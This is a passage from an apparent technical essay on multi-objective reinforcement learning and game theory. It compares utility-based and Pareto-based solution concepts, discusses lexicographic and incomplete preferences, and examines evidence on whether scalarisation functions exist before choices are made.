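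$$f_i\left(\mathbf{V}_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i})}\right) \ge f_i\left(\mathbf{V}_i^{(\pi'_i,\,\pi_{-i})}\right) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi'_i,$$

where π<sub>i</sub> is player i's strategy and π<sub>−i</sub> stands for everyone else's.

In 2023, Mannion and Rădulescu, in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, asked whether such equilibria lie on the Pareto front. They designed a small game in which both players receive the same payoff vector but may value it differently:

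| | Column player: L | Column player: R |
|---|---|---|
| Row player: L | (3,1) | (1,2) |
| Row player: R | (2,1) | (1,3) |

If the row player chooses L with probability p and the column player chooses L with probability q, the average payoff is

$$\mathbf{V} = (1 + q + pq,\; 3 - p - 2q + pq).$$

They tried two kinds of scalarisation function. One was the weighted sum, and the other was the Cobb-Douglas function

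$$f(\mathbf{V}) = V_1^{\,w}\, V_2^{\,1-w}.$$

They varied each player's probability of choosing L from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 joint strategies. They varied the two players' weights in the same way, for 10,201 pairs of preferences. For each pair of preferences, they looked for all the equilibria and checked which were on the front, which is the same for every pair.

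With weighted sums, at least one equilibrium was always Pareto optimal. If both players choose L, the payoff is (3,1). The row player can't gain by switching, because that would give (2,1), and the column player can't gain if their weight on the first objective is at least 1/3. If both choose R, the payoff is (1,3). The row player again can't gain by switching, and the column player can't if their weight is at most 2/3. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of the two outcomes is always an equilibrium, and both are on the Pareto front.

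With Cobb-Douglas functions, all the equilibria for some pairs of preferences were off the front, so an analyst who searched the front for a stable outcome would find none. This could happen when the players' preferences conflicted strongly, but also for some pairs whose scores agreed fairly well.

### One pair of preferences by hand

Suppose both players use Cobb-Douglas functions, with a weight on the first objective of 0.1 for the row player and 0.58 for the column player. If the row player always chooses R, the payoff is (1 + q, 3 − 2q). The column player's score is highest when

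$$\frac{0.58}{1+q} = \frac{0.84}{3-2q},$$

which gives q = 0.45 and a payoff of (1.45, 2.10). The row player could now choose L with some probability p, for a payoff of (1.45 + 0.45p, 2.10 − 0.55p). But this player cares mostly about the second objective, so p = 0 is best and neither player wants to move.

There is no other equilibrium. The row player starts to choose L only if q is above about 0.94. The column player sets q that high only if p is above 0.98, and the row player sets p that high only if q is above 0.96. But the column player never sets q above 0.95.

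This single equilibrium is not on the front, because p = 0.15 and q = 0.40 would give a payoff of (1.46, 2.11), which is better on both objectives. However, the row player could then return to R and get (1.40, 2.20), which they prefer, so the improvement wouldn't last without an agreement.

Mannion and Rădulescu note that their grid covers only some of the possible strategies, and leave a mathematical proof for future work. The calculation above allows every probability from 0 to 1, so for this pair the result doesn't depend on the grid. But moving to (1.46, 2.11) would raise each player's score by only about half a percent.

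The paper also tested whether players who learn independently reach these equilibria, using 100 runs of 20,000 rounds for each setting. Results were worst when the row player cared only about the first objective and the column player only about the second. The column player then always chooses R, so the first objective stays at 1 whatever the row player does, and the payoff can be anything from (1,2) to (1,3). No run reached (1,3), the only one of these payoffs on the front. This case depends on the row player giving the second objective a weight of exactly zero, since any positive weight would make R its best choice.

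### Does this favour the utility-based approach?

Mannion and Rădulescu present their results as the first empirical evidence for preferring the utility-based approach when there are several agents. They are right that stability depends on the players' functions. When preferences change, the equilibria change but the front doesn't, so the front alone can't identify a stable outcome.

The contrast between the two kinds of function is less general, because it comes from one small game. With weighted sums, too, every equilibrium can be off the front, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) gives a version as background in which two prisoners get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner gets 0 and the other gets −3. The two prisoners' payoffs can be treated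 as two objectives. If each prisoner puts a weight of 0.9 on their own payoff and 0.1 on the other's, defecting raises a prisoner's score from −1 to −0.3 when the other cooperates, and from −2.7 to −2 when the other defects. The only equilibrium is therefore (−2,−2), which (−1,−1) dominates.

If the prisoners could sign a binding agreement, they should choose from the front rather than aim for the stable outcome, (−2,−2). The same is true of a planner who can enforce an outcome, such as a regulator who sets the rules for both players in Mannion and Rădulescu's game. Rădulescu and colleagues, who support the utility-based approach, say in their survey that a negotiated deal may give every party more than the stable outcomes do, provided the parties have to keep to it. So the study supports using equilibria when nobody can enforce an agreement, but it isn't evidence against choosing from the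 front when somebody can.

### Games with no equilibrium

Sometimes there is no stable outcome at all. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, prove this with a game in which both players again receive the same vector:

| | Column player: L | Column player: M | Column player: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player: L | (4,0) | (3,1) | (2,2) |
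| Row player: M | (3,1) | (2,2) | (1,3) |
| Row player: R | (2,2) | (1,3) | (0,4) |

The row player adds the squares of the two average amounts and so prefers an uneven result. The column player multiplies them and so prefers an even one. Whatever the row player does, the column player can and will want to bring the average back to (2,2). But at (2,2) the row player scores 8, and can always do better by switching to L or R. If both are playing M, for example, switching to L gives (3,1) and a score of 10, so whatever the two are playing, at least one of them wants to change strategy.

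Under ESR, this can't happen in a game with finitely many players and actions. Each player can score every cell of the table in advance, which produces an ordinary game with single-number payoffs. John Nash proved that such games always have an equilibrium.

Röpke and colleagues showed that an equilibrium exists under SER if the players' scalarisation functions are continuous and *quasiconcave*. A function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two vectors never scores below the worse of the two. Cobb-Douglas functions meet this condition for positive payoffs, so Mannion and Rădulescu's game always has an equilibrium, even if it is off the front. A sum of squares doesn't meet the condition, and Röpke and colleagues give a game with no equilibrium in which both players use this function.

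### Equilibria without known preferences

Supporters of the axiomatic approach can respond by requiring the joint strategies in their solution set to be stable. A joint strategy is a *Pareto-Nash equilibrium* if no player, by changing only their own strategy, can improve one of their objectives without worsening another. *MOMAland* treats this as the axiomatic solution when players receive different rewards, and uses the ordinary Pareto front when they share the same reward.

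*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that every finite multi-objective game has a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, including games with many steps. It also proves that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that arise when every player uses a weighted sum of their objectives with strictly positive weights.

This set includes the equilibria that Mannion and Rădulescu found off the front. If a player's function is strictly increasing, any change of strategy that gives them a payoff Pareto-dominating their current one also raises their score, so every SER equilibrium for such functions is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. The strategies with payoff (1.45, 2.10), for instance, are also an equilibrium if both players use weighted sums, with a weight on the first objective of 0.1 for the row player and 2/3 for the column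 player.

But the set can be very large. In Mannion and Rădulescu's game, whenever q is strictly between 0 and 1, any change by either player improves one objective and worsens the other, so 10,001 of the 10,201 joint strategies on their grid are Pareto-Nash equilibria. In the game with no equilibrium, the two amounts always add up to 4, so every joint strategy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium and lies on the Pareto front, yet none is stable for the two players described. An analyst who doesn't know the scalarisation functions can list the candidate stable outcomes, but may not be able to tell whether any of them is stable.

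Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also object that the condition excludes too little when players are supposed to work as a team. They treat the players' preferences as something to choose. Two self-driving cars that meet at a junction without signals may collide if both put speed first, or both wait if both put safety first. Their method learns different weights for each member of a team, so that one car might yield while the other goes ahead. This is possible when one designer controls all the players and has a goal for the whole team, but the partners in the mine already have their own preferences.

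## Preferences no function represents and functions no policy maximises

The utility-based approach assumes that a scalarisation function can represent anyone's preferences, and that some available policy maximises that function. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) shows that both assumptions can fail, even with finitely many states and actions. It also proposes repairs, some of which work better than others.

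### Safety first, then speed

Suppose a bus company rates each timetable by a safety score and an average speed in km/h. It always takes the safer timetable and looks at speed only to break ties. It therefore prefers (90,25) to (90,20), and (90,20) to (89,60). Such preferences are *lexicographic*, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, by the first letter and then, if the first letters match, by the second. For two objectives,

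$$\mathbf{x} \succ_L \mathbf{y} \iff x_1 > y_1, \;\text{ or }\; x_1 = y_1 \text{ and } x_2 > y_2.$$

These preferences rank every pair of different vectors and contain no cycles. The company can easily act on them by finding the highest attainable safety score and then the fastest timetable that reaches it.

A function *represents* someone's preferences if it gives one option a higher score than another exactly when the person prefers it. No function with ordinary numbers as scores does this for the bus company if safety can vary continuously. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, credits the example to a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. The proof goes roughly as follows:

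1. Suppose that a function u represents the preferences, and that every safety score from 80 to 90 is attainable at both 20 and 25 km/h.
2. At any safety score x, the company prefers the faster timetable, so u(x,25) is higher than u(x,20). The two numbers mark off an interval of positive length.
3. The intervals for different safety scores can't overlap, because even the slower timetable at the higher safety score beats the faster one at the lower score.
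4. Every interval of positive length contains a fraction, so each safety score would need a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 80 and 90 than there are fractions, so u can't exist.

The proof doesn't apply to a finite list of options, which an analyst can number from worst to best. Rodriguez-Soto's example has three actions, worth (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the first objective has priority. The function 10x + y scores them 10, 1 and 11, which ranks them correctly.

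Randomising over the three actions adds a continuum of options. A policy that takes the third action with probability 0.95 and otherwise the second is worth (0.95,1). Under 10x + y it scores 10.5 and (1,0) scores 10, although (1,0) is better on the objective that has priority. A heavier weight on x would correct this pair but fail for a mixture closer to (1,1), so no weighted sum represents the preferences. The paper reaches the same conclusion by comparing mixtures of (1,0) and (0,1), but that comparison doesn't show it, because any weighted sum that favours the first objective orders those mixtures correctly.

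The problem also arises for people who don't put one objective above another. Banerjee extends Debreu's argument to preferences that apply one function first and use another to break ties. In one example, the first function is the total x₁ + x₂, and the second is x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which is higher for a more even split of the same total. A mine owner with these preferences ranks A and C above B, because each yields 9 thousand tonnes in total and B yields 8. If the owner judges by averages, the fair toss between A and C ranks first, because its average has the same total, split evenly. No function represents this owner's preferences over all possible amounts either.

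Economists usually rule such cases out by assumption. Blume's *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty* describes a "continuity" or "Archimedean" axiom which, combined with the other axioms of rational choice, implies that a real-valued utility function exists. Roughly, the axiom requires a clear preference to survive a small enough change in the options. The bus company violates this axiom. It prefers (90,25) to (90,20), but reverses that preference if the first timetable becomes less safe by any amount.

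Another response is to stop representing utility as a single number. *Decision Processes*, the 1954 volume that contains Debreu's paper, also includes one by Melvin Hausner that drops the Archimedean axiom. According to Suppes's (1955) review of the volume, Hausner's main result represents utilities as vectors, and a paper by Thrall applies such utilities to games by maximising the first component, then the second, and so on. A vector utility of this kind describes the bus company's preferences exactly, but it isn't a scalarisation function.

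### Matching only the best choice

A decision maker who will carry out one policy doesn't need a function that ranks all the others correctly. Rodriguez-Soto therefore asks only for a *quasi-representative* function, one whose best policies are exactly the ones the person likes best. The function 10x + y qualifies in the three-action example, even when randomising is allowed. It wrongly ranks (0.95,1) above (1,0), but (1,1) still has the highest score and is also the lexicographic choice.

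For lexicographic preferences over average outcomes, a weighted sum can always do this in a finite process, where the analyst only has to compare the finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Let δ be the smallest amount by which any of them misses the best level of the first objective, ignoring those that reach it. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest values of the second objective. Now score policies by Mx + y, with

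$$M > \frac{R}{\delta}.$$

A policy that misses the best level on the first objective loses at least Mδ and can gain at most R, which is less than Mδ, on the second, so it can't be optimal. An optimal policy therefore has the highest value on the second objective among the policies that reach the best level on the first.

Suppose the mine's owner gives the first mineral strict priority over the second. A yields 8 of the first mineral and the next-best policy, B, yields 4, so δ is 4. The second mineral ranges from 1 to 8, so R is 7. A therefore has the highest weighted sum for any M above 1.75. Because the weights are positive, a convex coverage set includes A even if the analyst who supplies it doesn't know about the owner's strict priority.

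This works well as a method of calculation, but it weakens the claim that the function belongs to the decision maker. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024), a forerunner of the paper, notes that a function may fit a preference in one decision process but not in another. For example, if the only options left are (1,0) and (0.95,1), 10x + y wrongly picks the second. Imitating the same preferences now takes a different weight, so the analyst can't learn the right weight by studying the user alone. The premise that every choice applies a function has to be weakened to the claim that some function would have led to the same choice from these particular policies.

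Rodriguez-Soto also defines a looser standard for learning algorithms, which rarely find an exact optimum. It requires only that the function's best policies have value vectors close to that of the preferred policy. People with lexicographic preferences might reject this standard, because they would not accept even a tiny loss of safety for a large gain in speed.

The axiomatic approach doesn't need any of these repairs. If one vector Pareto-dominates another, it is either higher on the first objective, or equal on the first and higher on the second, so the bus company prefers it. The same reasoning works for any number of objectives, so the lexicographic choice always lies on the front. But it is only one point at the edge of the front, and an analyst who knows the order of priority has no reason to compute the rest.

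### A function with no best policy

Even when a function does express someone's preferences, there may be no policy that maximises it. Rodriguez-Soto's example has a single decision between two actions, worth (1,0) and (0,1). A policy that takes the first with probability p has the value vector (p, 1 − p). The user judges by averages and has the function

$$u(x,y) = \frac{x}{2} + y + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

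This user cares more about the second objective, but gets a bonus as long as the first isn't neglected completely. The function is strictly increasing. For every positive p, the score is p/2 + (1 − p) + 1, which simplifies to 2 − p/2:

| Probability of the first action | Value vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.99) | 1.995 |
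| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Lowering p raises the score until p reaches zero, where the bonus disappears. Halving any positive p gives a better policy, so no policy is best.

The example depends on randomising, since the first action is better if the user has to pick one outright. It also depends on SER, since under ESR the two outcomes score 1.5 and 1, so a mixture scores 1 + p/2 and the first action is again best. Finally, it depends on the bonus starting just above zero. If the bonus required an average of at least 0.01, the policy with p = 0.01 would earn it and be the best available. The buyer described earlier causes no difficulty because that bonus, too, has a minimum that can be met exactly, four thousand tonnes of each mineral.

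ESR has its own version of the problem when the process never ends. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the decision maker repeatedly chooses between rewards of (1,0) and (0,1000), with a discount factor of 0.1. The score is the sum of the two discounted totals if both are above zero, and slightly negative otherwise. Choosing (1,0) at the first step and (0,1000) at every other step scores about 112. Delaying the choice of (1,0) until the second step scores about 1,011, and delaying it until the third scores about 1,101. Each extra step of delay raises the score, but never choosing (1,0) makes it negative.

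The functions in these examples jump. Rodriguez-Soto proves that under SER, if the function is continuous and the process is finite, some policy is best from any given starting state. This is because the attainable value vectors form a polytope, which is closed and bounded, and a continuous function reaches its maximum on any such set. The policy can be stationary, though it may have to randomise. Continuity is not necessary, since the function with a bonus for at least four thousand tonnes jumps and still has a best policy.

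A coverage set must contain a best policy for every function in the admissible family. If the family contains every strictly increasing function, and the decision maker judges by averages and may randomise, some functions may have no best policy, as in the example, and then no set of policies is a coverage set. The analyst can fix this by admitting only continuous, strictly increasing functions. In a finite process this doesn't shrink the solution, because every policy on the front still maximises some weighted sum with positive weights, and weighted sums are continuous. Alternatively, the analyst can accept a nearly best policy. In the example, any positive p up to 0.02 scores within 0.01 of the limit.

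The Pareto front doesn't help this user choose. Every mixture of the two actions is on the front, and for each one there is another that the user prefers. Noghin's result that the choice must lie on the front remains true, but only because the exclusion axiom rules out every vector, so the set of possible choices is empty. An analyst could deliver the complete front without noticing the problem, which would appear when the user tried to choose.

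### A mistaken claim about memory under ESR

For ESR, Rodriguez-Soto offers a similar theorem about continuous functions, under which some stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy, including those with memory. The theorem depends on the assumption that any total which can result from some policy can also result from a stationary one. Rodriguez-Soto conjectures this but does not prove it.

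The earlier case in which the best last action depends on whether past rewards were (5,0) or (3,3) is a counterexample. If both histories lead to the same state, a stationary policy scores at most 5.5, while one that uses past rewards scores 6. The function, which takes the smaller of the two objectives' totals, is continuous. The assumption also holds, because a stationary policy that chooses between the two last actions with equal probability can produce all four possible pairs of totals.

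The proof finds the best stationary policy but doesn't compare it with policies that have memory. A best policy exists in this example. When a process has finitely many states, actions and possible rewards and ends after a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies with memory, and under ESR no random policy beats the best of them. But an analyst who relied on the theorem and searched only stationary policies would miss the policy that scores 6.

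### When the best policy changes along the way

All these results concern a single starting state. In an ordinary decision process with one reward, some policy is best from every state at once. With several objectives, there may be no such policy, even for a smooth and strictly increasing function.

In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the first step gives (1,0) and leads to a second state, where the decision maker chooses between (0,6) and (4,4). The function adds the squares of the two totals.

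| Last action | Score from the first state | Score from the second state |
|---|---|---|
| (0,6) | 1² + 6² = 37 | 0² + 6² = 36 |
| (4,4) | 5² + 4² = 41 | 4² + 4² = 32 |

The best plan from the first state ends with (4,4), but from the second state (0,6) is better. Randomising doesn't help under either criterion. Rodriguez-Soto calls a policy *contradictory* if it looks best at the start but becomes suboptimal as the decision maker follows it. Most algorithms in the field check only the starting state, so they would return the policy that ends with (4,4) without revealing the conflict.

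Whether there is a real conflict depends on which rewards the function is supposed to score. The figures for the second state leave out the (1,0) already earned. A company that cares about its total for the whole season should still count that reward. The comparison is then 41 against 37 at both states, and the company keeps to its plan. The conflict is real if the person in charge at the second state cares only about future rewards, as a new manager might.

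Some functions avoid the conflict even if rewards are counted from zero at each state. Rodriguez-Soto proves that, under SER, a single deterministic stationary policy is best from every state for any strictly increasing transformation of a weighted sum, such as its cube. Under ESR, the guarantee covers weighted sums, with or without an added constant, but not other transformations of them.

The paper gives an example with one objective in which the best choice depends on the state from which rewards are counted. The first step pays 10, and the second offers either 19 for certain or an even chance of 30 or 10. Counted from the start, the gamble gives a total of 40 or 20, which the function values at 400 and 200, for an average of 300. The certain payment gives a total of 29, valued at 290, so the gamble is better. Counted from the second state, the gamble gives 30 or 10, valued at 300 and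 10, for an average of 155. The certain 19 is valued at 181, so it is now the better choice. Because the example has only one objective, it contradicts the paper's remark that contradictory policies occur only with several.

Pareto dominance is less sensitive to this problem. Adding the same past rewards to two options never changes whether one dominates the other, so neither (0,6) nor (4,4) dominates the other at either state. But the Pareto front avoids the conflict only by keeping both options, so someone still has to decide whether past rewards count.

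### Can a function always match the best choice?

Rodriguez-Soto's most general result about preferences is that a quasi-representative function exists whenever the preferences are complete and transitive and there is a most preferred policy at every state considered. Complete preferences rank every pair of options or treat the two as equally good. Rodriguez-Soto states the theorem for both SER and ESR.

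The SER version holds, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had already proved in 2024 for preferences over value vectors. The proof assigns a positive number to the most preferred vector at each state, with higher numbers for more preferred vectors, and zero to every other vector. The analyst can choose these numbers freely because an SER function scores value vectors directly.

But the resulting function has little practical use. For an owner who likes the fair toss between A and C best, it could give 1 to (4.5,4.5) and 0 to every other vector, including (5,5). The analyst has to know the best policy before writing down the function. Rodriguez-Soto hopes that quasi-representative functions will help algorithms compare policies as they learn, but this one gives the same score to every policy except the best. The weighted sum for lexicographic preferences is much more helpful because it also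 rewards progress towards the best policy.

The ESR version is false as stated. Its proof follows the same steps but freely assigns expected scores to whole distributions of outcomes. An ESR function doesn't allow this, because it scores individual outcomes, and those scores determine the expected score of every mixture.

Consider an owner who likes the 50/50 mixture of A and C best, because it gives the two villages the same chance of the large haul. Suppose A and C are the only actions and the owner ranks mixtures by how close the odds are to even. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they have a single best policy, so they meet all three conditions. If the owner takes A with probability p, the ESR score is

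$$p\,u(8,1) + (1-p)\,u(1,8).$$

As before, a mixture can't score higher than the best of its parts, so the fair toss can be among the best policies only if u(8,1) and u(1,8) are equal. But then A, C and every other mixture score the same as the fair toss. No function makes the fair toss the only best policy, so no quasi-representative function exists for this owner.

In the proof, the fair toss would get an expected score of 1 while A and C would each get 0, which is impossible because the average of 0 and 0 is 0. The theorem therefore needs a condition on how preferences treat mixtures, in addition to completeness, transitivity and the existence of a best policy. Standard expected utility theory uses the *independence axiom*, which implies that someone who considers A and C equally good must consider any coin toss between them just as good. This owner prefers the fair toss because it is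 meant to be fair to both villages, and that reason is hard to call irrational.

In the utility-based approach, an ESR analysis can therefore leave out the policy this owner wants. When A and C are the only actions, the set {A, C} contains a best policy for every ESR function, so the analyst has no reason to offer a mixture. The analyst could instead use the SER function that scores each policy by the smaller of its two average yields, and this function ranks the fair toss first.

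The Pareto front of average yields includes the fair toss without any function, but only because of the figures in this example. If B were also available and yielded (5,5), it would dominate the toss and remove it from the front, even if the owner valued equal chances enough to prefer the toss to a certain (5,5).

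## Whether the scalarisation function belongs to the problem definition

The owner who valued equal chances knew which policy to choose, but no ESR function could represent that choice. The utility-based approach nevertheless includes a scalarisation function in the definition of every problem. Whether it belongs there depends on whether the function is something people already have, which an analyst tries to discover, or only a description that an analyst can fit to their choices afterwards.

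Researchers have put the function in three different places. For the mine without coin tosses, they lead to different solutions:

| Where the function goes | What the analyst writes down | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a single reward | One number a week, 0.7 × the first mineral + 0.3 × the second | A |
| Beside a vector of rewards | The tonnes of each mineral, and the weights the company might have | A and C, or A alone if the first weight is at least 0.6 |
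| With the person who chooses | The tonnes of each mineral | A, B and C |

The best argument for a single reward is that it makes the problem complete, so standard methods can find the best policy and nobody has to pick from a list afterwards. If the company has settled on its weights, recording the two minerals separately may seem unnecessary.

Specifying the scalarisation function separately from the rewards distinguishes what the mine yields from what the company wants. Geologists know about the yields and owners know about the company's preferences, and the yields can change without the preferences changing, or vice versa. The analyst can also use partial knowledge of the function, which is how B is ruled out in the second row.

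The argument for leaving the scalarisation function to the chooser is that an analyst can check predicted yields against measured yields, but cannot check a predicted preference until somebody chooses. If the predicted preference is wrong, the analyst may discard the policy the owner would have chosen, and the owner may never learn that it existed.

### Two readings of the premise

Roijers and colleagues reject this last arrangement because they assume that every final choice applies a scalarisation function anyway. This assumption can be read in a weak or a strong sense.

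On the weak reading, some function gives the chosen policy the highest score. This is always true, because a function can give the chosen policy 1 and every other policy 0. It is true even if a manager picks D by drawing lots. If the function must be strictly increasing, it cannot rank D first, but it can rank any policy on the front first by including a large enough bonus for matching that policy's yields.

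The same triviality appears in the debate about rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that a reward can always express the goal of following one given policy, by giving +1 for every action the policy would take and −1 for any other. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) likewise grant that a designer can encode any behaviour in a reward chosen to induce it, but they say they intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger.

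On the strong reading, the function exists before the choice, stays the same whatever list the analyst presents, and determines which choice is correct. If an owner values the product of the two amounts but picks A by mistake, the choice is wrong even though another function would fit it.

Deriving solution sets requires more than the weak reading. If the analyst offers only A and the manager takes it, a function that gives a large bonus to the yields of A fits the choice, because it ranks A first. The list therefore contained the best policy for that function. The same reasoning would approve a list with only B or only C, so any single policy from the front would count as a complete solution. To say that an owner lost something because B was missing, we have to assume that the owner's function would have been the same with B on the list.

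The derivation doesn't need all of the strong reading, however. Suppose the managers have no view about the two minerals yet, but will certainly form one that amounts to a weighted sum and doesn't depend on the list. The analyst can then safely give them A and C. The analyst needs a guarantee that the managers' eventual function will belong to the admissible family and be the same for every list.

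### Preferences that form during the questions

Psychologists have found that this guarantee often fails. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed evidence that people often work out their preferences only when asked, and that their answers depend on the form of the question.

In one of the experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1973, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*) offered pairs of bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose between the bets and, separately, named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the riskier one.

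*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) is more relevant here because its options differ on two objectives. Participants read that about 600 people a year died in traffic accidents in Israel, and compared two safety programmes. One would cut deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose directly, 67% took the more expensive programme. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% gave answers that implied a preference for the more expensive one.

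The programmes differ by 70 lives and 43 million dollars, or about 614,000 dollars per life. Direct choices suggest that most people value a life at more than this, but the fill-in answers suggest that almost nobody does. An analyst who used the fill-in answers to set bounds on the weights would delete the more expensive programme, which two thirds of people choose when they see it. An analyst who stopped at the Pareto front would keep both programmes, because neither dominates the other.

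Later work found that irrelevant numbers can affect valuations too. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *"Coherent Arbitrariness"*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest digits offered 56 dollars on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered 16. Nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a less elaborate computer accessory. Their ranking of similar goods was stable, but the digits changed the rate at which they would exchange those goods for money, which is the kind of rate a scalarisation function has to supply.

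Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), however, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found weak or no anchoring effects on what people would pay for common goods. The economist Charles Plott has proposed that people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. This might support the strong reading for a daily commuter, who gets both, but less so for a council that will build only one dam.

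Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, answer evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing how people express a goal from how they pursue it. This distinction covers people who know what they want and make a mistake, but not the participants in the traffic study, who were expressing the goal itself.

How much damage this does depends on the family of functions. None of these studies suggests that people prefer more deaths at the same cost, so a family containing every strictly increasing function is fairly safe. A family with narrow bounds taken from a questionnaire is much less safe. Market prices are safe because they exist regardless of what the manager thinks.

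The evidence is also awkward for those who leave the function with the chooser. If the form of the question influences the answer, the way an analyst displays the front may do so too. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that people choose an option more often when the list includes another that it dominates but its rivals do not. In the mine example, B dominates D while A and C don't, so leaving D on the list might attract owners to B. A direct choice is therefore not necessarily the true preference, even if choosing from actual policies is easier than stating weights, as both camps say.

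Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) concluded in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that people who measure values should work like architects, who build something defensible, rather than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. On this view, the council and the analyst build the scalarisation function together. The function can still guide the choice, but nobody can check it against an earlier one, because the council didn't have one at the start.

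### Options on a par

People may also lack a complete ranking even after thinking as carefully as anyone could. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options *on a par*.

Suppose a manager has studied A and C and thinks that neither is better. The analyst then finds a way to raise A from (8,1) to (8.1,1). If A and C had been equally good, the improved A would have to be better than C. But the manager may still think that neither is better, and this does not seem confused. No strictly increasing function can reproduce these judgements, because it would have to give A and C the same score and so score the improved A above C.

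The manager might still be unable to compare the two, but Chang uses a different example to argue against this. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to be the more creative artist, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors leading from the terrible one up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the one before. Chang finds it implausible that one small step would make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart.

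Others explain the same judgements without a new relation. The manager may have a definite preference and not know it, in which case the strong reading still holds. Or "better" may be vague, as "tall" is, so some cases have no definite answer. If the options really are on a par, no function existed beforehand that made A or C the correct choice. In later work, Chang argues that people can then give themselves a reason for one option by committing to it. A function that favoured A would come from that commitment, so the function couldn't have guided the choice to commit.

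The same difficulty arises with rewards. Bowling and colleagues' first axiom, *completeness*, requires either a preference or indifference between every pair of options. They note that being equally happy with an apple or a banana is not the same as having no preference, and point to Chang's work on virtues such as justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot express goals that allow for incomparable or incommensurable values. The paper asks researchers to recognise this restriction and consider other ways to describe goals, but not to give up rewards.

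### A set of functions in place of one

A supporter of the utility-based approach can reply that the admissible family was a set all along. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved a theorem that makes this reply precise. They considered preferences over *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. If the preferences are transitive, continuous and satisfy the independence axiom, but may leave pairs unranked, then a set 𝓤 of functions exists such that, for any lotteries P and Q,

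$$P \succsim Q \iff \mathbb{E}_P[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[u] \;\text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

One lottery is at least as good as another (written ≿) exactly when every function in the set ranks it at least as high.

Suppose 𝓤 contains the weighted sums with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on the first mineral. As before, A scores below C at 0.4 and above it at 0.6, so neither is better. The improved A scores above A at every weight but still below C at 0.4, so it is not better than C either. The set therefore reproduces the small-improvement judgements that no single function could.

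This is a good reply to the charge that incomplete preferences defy mathematics, but it is inconsistent with the strong reading, on which one function determines the correct choice. Here the whole set of functions represents the preference, and the set doesn't determine whether to take A or C. If the manager takes A, the theorem doesn't imply that the manager applied one of those functions. The person still has to make the final choice, as in the axiomatic approach.

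The family of scalarisation functions also means something different when preferences are incomplete than when market prices are unknown. If prices are unknown, the family contains the functions that might turn out to be the true one, and the user can identify it once the prices are known in the morning. If preferences are incomplete, there is no true function to identify. An analyst who gives each function a probability to calculate expected utility then can't interpret that probability as the chance that the function is the user's.

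The theorem alone also doesn't justify deleting B when the company rules out coin tosses. B passes the theorem's pairwise test, so the analyst still needs Levi's stricter test to remove it. Because the theorem assumes independence, it doesn't cover the owner who values equal chances.

Even so, the analyst can write down a set of functions. The problem can include the statement "more of either mineral is better, and the weight is between 0.4 and 0.6" without including the choice between A and C.

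### Why keep a vector at all?

If the scalarisation function belongs to the problem definition, one could object that the reward vector is unnecessary and that the analyst should compute the function, use the result as a single reward and apply ordinary methods. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that this is always possible.

Silver, Sutton and colleagues defend the related claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. In their example, a squirrel needs perception, memory and social skill just to avoid hunger. They treat reward as a single number and say that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-averse or risk-seeking utilities. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised formulation and expect a solution to the general problem to solve the special cases too.

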